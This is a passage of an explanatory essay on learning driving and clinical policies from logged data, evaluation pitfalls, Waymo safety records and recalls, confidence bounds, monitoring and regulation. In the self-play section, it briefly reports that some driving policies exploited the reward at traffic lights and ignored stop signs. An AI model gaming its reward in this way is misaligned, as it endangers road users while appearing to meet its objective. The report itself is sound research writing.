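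Running DAgger in a simulator is safe, but the recovery behavior the policy learns is then only as realistic as the simulator. DAgger no longer learns from logs alone once the policy begins to drive, which happens in the first round.

### Copying a sign of braking instead of its cause

A cloned driver can also predict the logged actions well for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues imagine two models trained on the same drives. One receives camera images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly. On the road, the light never comes on because the model never starts to brake. The second model has less information, so it has to learn to brake when there is a pedestrian in front of the car.

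This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy responds to something that accompanies an action instead of to the action's cause. It differs from the hidden confounding in medical records because the log includes the cause, the pedestrian. The policy still relies on the light because the light is easier to learn from.

A model trained on recorded driving can also learn to continue the car's recent motion instead of responding to the road. Suppose a driver brakes 20 times in an hour and the log records ten actions a second. A model that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which is 40 times in 36,000 steps. It is 99.9% accurate, but it would never start braking. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network given the car's past positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down.

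De Haan and colleagues cite a comparison of two models in a realistic video game. The model that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than the one that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. Collision counts varied widely, but the model that predicted better clearly drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy trains one network that can work with any subset of the recorded factors, then finds the right subset by letting the network drive with different ones or by asking an expert. With 20 factors there are about a million subsets, and the log can't show which is right. Other remedies avoid interaction by using knowledge from outside the log. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*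 (2020) assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading factor. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human drivers looked. Developers can also test for causal confusion in simulation by changing the suspected cause. In such a test, Bansal and colleagues' final model responded correctly in all 20 scenarios with and without stop signs.

### Inventing mistakes for the car to correct

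To teach the policy to recover from errors without letting it drive, Bansal and colleagues altered the logged trajectories. They shifted the car at the midpoint of a trajectory by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the training also penalised predicted positions that overlapped other objects or the area off the road. For a random half of the examples, the final model learned from these penalties without having to imitate the driver.

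Bansal and colleagues compared the models in simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario. When the car started off-centre and at an angle before a bend, plain behaviour cloning never recovered, while the final model always did. When a parked car partly blocked the road, the final model hit it in 10% of cases and the other versions in about half. The final model was not always the best, since it sometimes tried to pass a slow car too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car, though they say it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

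This method is still offline because it needs no interaction, but it relies on information that isn't in the log. The recovery paths come from a curve-fitting procedure, and the penalties come from the designers' knowledge that collisions are bad.

### Adding a reward for staying safe

Lu and colleagues, also at Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Their policy maximises

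$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, when it turns negative. In familiar situations the policy mostly copies people, and where the log has little to copy, the reward takes over.

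Test scenarios were ranked by a separate model's estimate of how likely a collision or near miss was. The table compares policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenarios. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the distance the human driver covered.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
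| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method in the hardest scenarios. Across all scenarios, it had slightly more failures than that method and covered less distance. Part of its safety may come from driving more slowly, since it was not rewarded for progress. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without a major loss of safety.

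In this method, the log supplies the opening scene, the driving to imitate and the movements of other road users. The policy learns the results of its own actions from a simulated vehicle, so it no longer learns from logs alone. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. Of 40 failures of the combined method that the researchers examined, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was not where the human driver had been.

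### Training without human drivers

More recent systems rely even less on logged actions. *RAD* (2025) rebuilds recorded streets as photorealistic 3D scenes and trains a policy in them with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The streets still come from the log, but the policy can also train on views from positions the recorded car never reached.

In *self-play*, copies of a policy control many simulated vehicles at once and learn by driving among each other. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains its first policy on maps from nuPlan but none of nuPlan's recorded driving, and its simulator chooses the starting positions and destinations. The policy has to keep driving from the situations its own mistakes create. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts near the edge of the road. A model trained by self-play slows down and returns to its lane, while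 the same model trained by behaviour cloning drifts off the road.

Self-play can produce policies that cooperate well with each other but badly with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They negotiated intersections without collisions in purpose-built tests, but they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles to give way. Self-play also doesn't always improve on simpler simulation. In *DriveZero* (2026), even with twice as many training updates, a policy trained with up to ten copies of itself did only about as well on average as one trained among replayed and rule-based traffic.

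A small amount of human driving data may correct these habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added 30 minutes of recorded driving to self-play, which they say is 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use. Their policies could coordinate with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the policies, so the result doesn't yet show that people would find it easy to share a road with them.

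### Why a good imitator can be a bad driver

An *open-loop test* measures how far a planner's path is from the one a human took in the same recorded situation. The plan never moves the car. In a *closed-loop test*, the planner controls a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Bansal and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning had smaller open-loop errors than their final model, even though the final model drove far better in closed-loop tests.

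Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores combine measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed and comfort. All scores run from 0 to 100.

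| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned, sees no other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
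| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planner with the best open-loop score, which measures how closely a predicted path matches the one the human drove, receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion. It outscores planners that also receive information about other vehicles. Most of the distance error over eight seconds depends on the driver's lane and speed, whereas avoiding a collision may need only a small change to the path. A planner that safely chooses a different lane from the human therefore scores poorly, while one that predicts the right lane but makes small errors at every step can score well and still leave the road when it controls the car.

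PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without any change in how the car drives. It uses the plan from PDM-Closed, with a learned module that corrects only the part more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives just as before, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

These results are good evidence against choosing a planner by its open-loop error, but they don't prove that rule-based planners drive better than learned ones on real roads. PDM-Closed chooses among 15 possible paths with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, so it is partly optimising for the test. The simulator also gives every planner a perfect map and error-free information about other road users.

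Closed-loop tests with camera images take a lot of computation because the simulator must draw a new view whenever the car leaves its recorded path. *NAVSIM* (2024) is a compromise. As *BLUE* (2026) describes it, the planner receives one real scene and produces a four-second plan. A simulated car follows the plan, and the test scores collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. The test no longer penalises a safe path just for differing from the human driver's. But the planner can't respond to the result of its plan, so the test can't detect errors that build up over time.

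The second version, from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds artificial views from places near the recorded path, so the planner also has to continue from positions the human driver didn't reach. The second version's score also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). The same paper uses HUGSIM, a simulator that redraws the scene after every step and lets surrounding vehicles react. It is closer to real driving, but depends more on the quality of its artificial images and simulated drivers.

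### What simulated road users leave out

Replayed road users move realistically as long as the tested car stays close to the recorded path. If the car brakes earlier than the human did, the replayed vehicle behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which this kind of problem caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

In nuPlan's reacting traffic, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets their acceleration as

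$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta} - \Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ a safety margin. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ control how strongly it accelerates. The only other road user in the formula is the vehicle ahead. A driver simulated with this formula doesn't respond to a car edging out of a side road, wave someone through or get impatient.

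*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this reacting traffic may favour planners that use the same model as the simulated vehicles. That can't fully explain the success of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, because it scored almost the same among replayed vehicles. The human driver's own path is clearer evidence of a problem, because it scored 94 among replayed vehicles and only 80 among reacting ones. The simulated vehicles evidently didn't behave like the people who were there, so PDM-Closed's higher score of 92 among them doesn't mean it drives better than a human.

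### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Real traffic avoids these problems, but deaths are so rare that a road test takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $r$, this probability must be at most 5%:

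$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Human drivers in America had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing a rate half as high as the human one would take 550 million miles without a death.

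*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a newer human rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles. Robotaxi fleets now cover distances close to this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026.

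Waymo has changed its software repeatedly, however, so those miles were driven by several policies. The miles driven by an older version are logged data from a behaviour policy, and the current version is the target policy. The older miles count fully only if the updates since then changed nothing that affects fatal crashes. The national death rate also includes rural roads and motorways, whereas robotaxis have mostly driven in cities.

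### What the crash records show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury crashes takes far fewer miles. At the 2018 American rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives less than 4 million miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A study of insurance claims also found substantial reductions. These studies are much stronger evidence than simulation because they count real crashes. But they need mileage data that only the operator has, so outsiders can't repeat them for companies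 that don't publish it.

Comparisons of crash rates between automated cars and human drivers also depend on what counts as a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counts 648 reported crashes of automated cars in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, or about 5.6 per million. Human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The higher rate doesn't mean that automated cars crash more often, because their operators have to report many minor contacts that human drivers never report to the police.

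The trend in incident rates is less certain than the comparison with human drivers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents per million automated miles in the United States fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's milestones and assumed market share. Mileage also roughly tripled, so by these estimates total incidents nearly doubled.

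### Rare situations behind a good average

Self-driving cars can have a low injury rate and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. School buses are the best-documented example. US drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, one of them just after a pupil had crossed in front of the car. In the same report, Waymo claims its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. No one had been hurt in the school-bus incidents, so they didn't affect the injury figures.

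Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In November 2026, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had reported the fix as complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

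Other recalls in 2026 also concerned unusual conditions:

| Situation | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | An empty car slowed down but entered a flooded stretch with a 40 mph limit; Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles | Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) |
| Freeway construction zones | Cars drove into closed zones at least 13 times; Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles | Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) |
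| Police directing traffic | A car collided after following an officer's signals, when something briefly blocked the officer from view | The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) |

Construction zones remained a problem after the first recall. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes.

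Waymo has not published what its training data contained, so nobody outside the company can tell whether these situations were missing, too rare, or badly learned. The police case suggests that a gap can be very specific, since a log might contain thousands of examples of officers directing traffic but none of an officer who disappears behind a lorry halfway through a signal.

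## What evidence should be required before and after deployment?

When a hospital replaces current practice with a learned policy, it can only estimate the new policy's results in advance. One safeguard is to adopt the policy only if its value is very probably higher than that of current practice. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this rule into an algorithm. The user chooses a minimum value, such as the value of current practice, and an acceptable error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm returns a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its value reaches the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its current practice.

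### A lower bound as a condition for release

The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to find one candidate policy and tests it once on the rest. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. Suppose the total reward of every trajectory lies between 0 and 1, and no importance weight can exceed $b$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \hat{V}_{\text{IS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

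With 1,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0387. If the largest possible weight is 200, as it is for the untreated severe patients in the log of 1,000, the margin is about 7.7, which is useless because the value cannot exceed 1. If the largest possible weight is 2, the margin is about 0.08. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2,400 trajectories with a maximum weight of 2 and about 24 million with a maximum weight of 200.

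Long sequences make the problem far worse. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested several bounds on 100,000 simulated trajectories of a car climbing a hill. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in theory one could have exceeded two billion. Because Hoeffding's lower bound depends on the range of possible values, it was −5,831,000.

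Their own bound was 0.154. It caps the weighted rewards, which can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. It also uses the observed variance and chooses the cap on a separate 5% of the data. In the log of 1,000 patients, a cap of 10 gives the "treat nobody" policy a lower bound of about 0.44, even if both untreated severe patients survive. Current practice achieves 0.85, so the hospital would correctly reject the policy.

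If rewards are never negative, the bound also remains valid when the log lacks some of the target policy's actions. Importance sampling counts the missing trajectories as zero and so underestimates the policy's value. Gaps in coverage therefore lead evaluators to reject a policy rather than wrongly approve it.

A candidate policy is more likely to pass if it stays close to current practice, so Thomas and colleagues also search among mixtures of the old and new policies. For a single decision, a mixture that follows the new policy 5% of the time reduces a weight of 200 to about 11, but gives up most of any benefit. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the same idea to buses that can leave their route to collect passengers. It trains a policy to maximise an estimated lower bound, then uses that bound to decide whether to replace the existing rule.

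### What the bound leaves untested

The bound assumes that the behaviour probabilities are right and that the record contains every confounder. The drug described earlier helped every kind of patient but seemed harmful because doctors gave it mostly to those who looked ill. In that log, "treat nobody" has a maximum weight of 2 and an estimated survival rate of 82%. With 10,000 such records, the lower bound is about 80%, above the 74.5% under current practice. The algorithm would approve the policy, and deploying it would reduce survival to 70%.

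The bound also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and respond in the same way. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantee is only approximate when this assumption fails. The bound further assumes that people will follow the policy and that trajectories are independent, which is doubtful if one doctor treated many of the patients.

Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point. If each update has up to a $\delta$ chance of approving a bad policy, the chance of having approved at least one after $k$ updates can be as high as $k\delta$. Ten updates at 5% each could bring it to 50%. A hospital can keep the total to 5% by testing each of the ten updates at 0.5%, but this requires more data.

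A higher average value can also hide a specific harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define the harm separately. If $g$ measures how far a policy exceeds the acceptable level of harm, the algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

They call such algorithms *Seldonian*. In a simulation of insulin dosing before meals, they compared one with a standard algorithm whose reward already penalised low blood sugar. The standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials and found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers call this a proof of principle and do not recommend giving the learned doses to patients.

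Even direct tests of a policy leave considerable uncertainty about average harm. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) ran each policy 100 times in simulation and found that the bound on average harm depended mostly on the range of possible harm. At 95% confidence, the part of the bound due to that range is about 9% of the range. Estimating how often runs exceed a safety limit takes less data. If none of 100 runs exceeds the limit, the true rate is probably below 3%.

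### Leaving unfamiliar cases to someone else

A system can limit its recommendations to cases the log covers. One way is to measure how far a new patient's state and the recommended action are from the nearest logged examples, and to abstain when that distance exceeds a threshold. The developers might set the threshold so that 1% of held-out logged decisions exceed it. When the system abstains, the doctor decides or an existing rule applies.

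Abstention makes a policy safer and easier to approve. If the system leaves severe patients to the doctors' usual practice and withholds treatment only from mild ones, the largest weight in the log of 1,000 patients falls from 200 to about 1.1. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) replaces each abstention with the baseline policy, then computes a lower bound on the difference in value between the combined policy and the baseline. Patients for whom the two policies agree add nothing to that difference. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method approved a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

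A policy may abstain for reasons other than scarce data, and the reason affects which safeguards it needs. The diuretic policy from Michigan often defers to doctors because the choice seems unimportant, so it needed separate safeguards against rare actions. A distance check can compare only what the system records, so it cannot distinguish a patient with an unrecorded allergy from otherwise similar patients.

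Handing a decision to a person works only if that person is ready to take it. A doctor who gets an alert about tomorrow's diuretic dose has time to read the notes. A car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in five seconds, and in that time a driver who was looking at a phone must look up, understand the situation and steer. The system also hands over when conditions are unusual, so the driver has to handle the hardest situations without preparation.

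A self-driving car needs a fallback it can carry out itself, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside. That fallback needs testing too, since a stopped car in a closed freeway lane or on a level crossing is dangerous. In a hospital, the equivalent might be to continue the current dose until a doctor arrives, but this can also harm a patient who is deteriorating.

### From records to routine use

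Zhao arranges the evidence for healthcare policies as a ladder with six rungs. Researchers first justify the states, actions and rewards, then check whether the data can support the comparison, estimate the policy's value, and stress-test it under other assumptions. After that come prospective studies and monitoring throughout the system's use. In practice, a policy would pass through stages like these:

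| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective checks | Researchers test the policy on records from later years and other sites | Poor coverage, preparation errors, results that depend on one setting | Whether hidden reasons explain the benefit |
| Silent running | The system receives live data, but nobody sees its advice | Late or missing inputs, unfamiliar states, implausible advice | What would happen if anyone followed it |
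| Supervised advice | Staff see the advice and decide | Which advice they accept, and how long they take | Whether outcomes improve |
| Controlled trial | Chance determines where or for whom staff use the system | The average effect of introducing it | Rare harms, and effects elsewhere or later |
| Monitored use | The system becomes part of normal work | Rare failures and gradual changes | What would have happened without it |

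Zhao's ladder is useful mainly because it distinguishes a policy's high estimated value from evidence that the policy improves care. Zhao proposes that every study state the highest rung it has reached, which would be a retrospective rung for most of the sepsis policies. But the ladder comes from a narrative review by one author, and nobody has tested whether projects that follow it turn out better. It also sets no minimum standard for each rung, so a team could report an effective sample size of 12 and move on to the next.

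The ladder also puts silent trials and controlled rollouts on the same rung, although a silent trial provides no evidence about the effect on patients. Zhao's claim that the higher rungs depend on the lower ones is only partly right. A well-run randomised trial gives a valid result even if the off-policy estimate that prompted it was wrong, but the earlier evidence is needed to judge whether the trial is ethical and worth running.

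If 20% of patients die under usual care, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. Driving has no close equivalent to such a trial, and companies instead compare their vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers.

A trial also has to test the system as people will use it, because its effect depends on which advice doctors accept, not just how much. Doctors may accept only the advice they already agreed with, in which case nothing changes, or reject it mostly when they have information the system lacks. The trial should therefore compare wards that have the system with wards that don't. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with the rest would bring back the confounding that randomisation removes.

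### Exploring within limits set in advance

Micro-randomised trials let a system explore within strict limits. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies of a walking app, with helping to establish the method. Researchers compare how much people walk soon after the app sends a suggestion with how much they walk when it sends none.

Before the trial starts, the designers decide which messages are acceptable, how many a person may receive in a day, and when the app must send nothing, for example while the person is driving. They can also require every probability to stay between, say, 20% and 80%. A learning algorithm may then favour the suggestions that seem to work, but it must keep trying the alternatives. With a minimum probability of 20%, no weight for a single decision exceeds 5. The app also stores the exact probabilities.

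Forty people making five such decisions a day for six weeks would produce 8,400 randomised decisions, although decisions by the same person are not fully independent. The log would cover every permitted action in each situation that occurs often enough, which hospital records rarely do.

Such trials are best at measuring immediate effects. A prompt may lead someone to walk in the next half hour without improving their fitness a year later. Zhao also warns that people get used to repeated messages or tire of them, so a missing response may mean the person has given up on the app.

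### What changes after release

A new site can differ in which patients arrive, how they respond and what the measurements mean. A hospital with sicker patients will use the policy in states that were rare in the original log. A hospital with fewer nurses may give the same recommended dose an hour later. If a new laboratory machine reads lactate 10% higher, the policy will treat the same patients as sicker. Recalibrating the machine would correct that error, but relearning which patients respond to a drug would not.

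Populations also change within one hospital. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, mortality was 5.2% among the 2015 to 2018 stays used for development and 6.2% among the 2019 stays used for testing. A random split would have mixed the years and hidden this difference. Zhao recommends splitting data by time and by site for this reason. These splits still do not test a policy in the new situations its own actions create.

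After deployment, the policy's own decisions enter the next log, so the more consistently doctors follow the policy, the less a hospital can learn from its records about whether the policy is still right. Suppose doctors follow a recommendation to start a drug early 98% of the time. A later estimate of the effect of waiting would need to give the other 2% of cases weights of 50, and it would rest on patients for whom doctors had a special reason to wait.

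The feedback can also entrench a mistake. Zhao gives the example of a system that allocates care. If the system gives a group fewer resources, the group benefits less, and the new data then seem to justify giving that group less again.

Hospitals can limit the damage by recording more than the final treatment. The log should include the software version, the recommendation, whether the doctor saw it, what the patient received and the reason for any override. When two options seem equally good, the system can keep choosing between them at random and record the probability of each.

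### What to monitor and when to withdraw

Deaths and serious crashes are too rare to be the only warning signs, and other measures can reveal problems earlier. If a policy causes serious harm once in 1,000 uses, it takes about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

| Measure | What a change may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar states | New patients, roads or equipment | Hand over those cases and check the inputs |
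| Frequency of each recommendation | Faulty data or a change in the population | Compare with the silent-running period |
| Overrides and their reasons | Advice that is wrong, late or unclear | Review the cases with the staff concerned |
| Outcomes by site and group | Harm that the overall average hides | Suspend the system for that site or group |
| Breaches of a fixed limit, such as a maximum dose | A fault in the software or its safeguards | Stop at once |

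The hospital should choose its alarm thresholds before release. If it tests outcomes every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%, assuming the months are independent. Sequential tests avoid this by accounting for repeated looks at the data. Without them, staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

Suspending a policy should require less evidence than releasing it. Before release, the developer has to show that the policy is probably better than the previous practice. After release, waiting for proof that it is worse exposes more people to the suspected harm, whereas returning to the previous practice usually carries little risk. This argument holds only if the previous practice is still available, so staff need to keep their skills and the old software has to keep working. A corrected version is a new policy and needs its own evidence, as the violations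 that continued after Waymo's school-bus update showed.

### What the rules required in late 2026

American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software must not analyse images or signals, must use ordinary medical information, must support a clinician's judgement instead of issuing commands, and must explain the basis of its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which updated its interpretation in January 2026, treats a single test result as ordinary information but repeated or continuous measurements as a pattern or signal.

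A sepsis policy that follows blood pressure hour by hour would therefore probably count as a device. Software that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's history may escape review, because the FDA includes it among its examples of software for which it may choose not to enforce the device rules. The guidance is not legally binding (Mondaq, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

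Legal commentators disagree about how the FDA treats software for urgent decisions. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA dropped time pressure as a factor in deciding whether software merely supports a clinician. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026) adds that the FDA moved time pressure to the criterion on explaining the advice. On this more detailed reading, software for urgent decisions is still more likely to need review, which makes sense because a doctor has little time to check its advice.

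In January, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* reports that the agency's commissioner promised a new framework for AI that would emphasize monitoring after release. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, but this request imposes no requirements. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

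American law lets a medical device manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to a device in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, updates that stay within it need no new application. The plan describes how the manufacturer will test each change, so it could require a lower bound on the updated policy's value or a check of the logged data's coverage, but the law prescribes neither. European medical device law requires a clinical evaluation before sale and follow-up afterwards.

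The European Union's AI Act also requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties, which did not yet apply in October 2026, will cover some educational software, including systems that assess pupils and use the results to steer their learning. The United States has no federal approval process for such software, but its main education law ranks evidence for programmes that schools buy with certain federal funds, with randomised experiments at the top.

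American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal regulator requires reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles and can seek recalls, and some states also require permits. The European Union requires approval before sale for fully automated vehicles, and its rules list traffic scenarios that the manufacturer must consider. That list is the closest of these measures to a coverage requirement, which would check whether the training data contained the actions the car takes, but it concerns the situations in which the car is tested.

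None of these rules expressly requires evidence that the logged data cover a policy's recommended actions. Representative data may lack that coverage. The log of 1,000 patients could represent a hospital's patients perfectly and still contain only two severe patients who went untreated. A regulator could ask developers to list the situations where the policy departs from current practice. For each situation, it could ask them to report how many logged cases followed the recommended action, how large the weights are, and what the system does when there are too few such cases.
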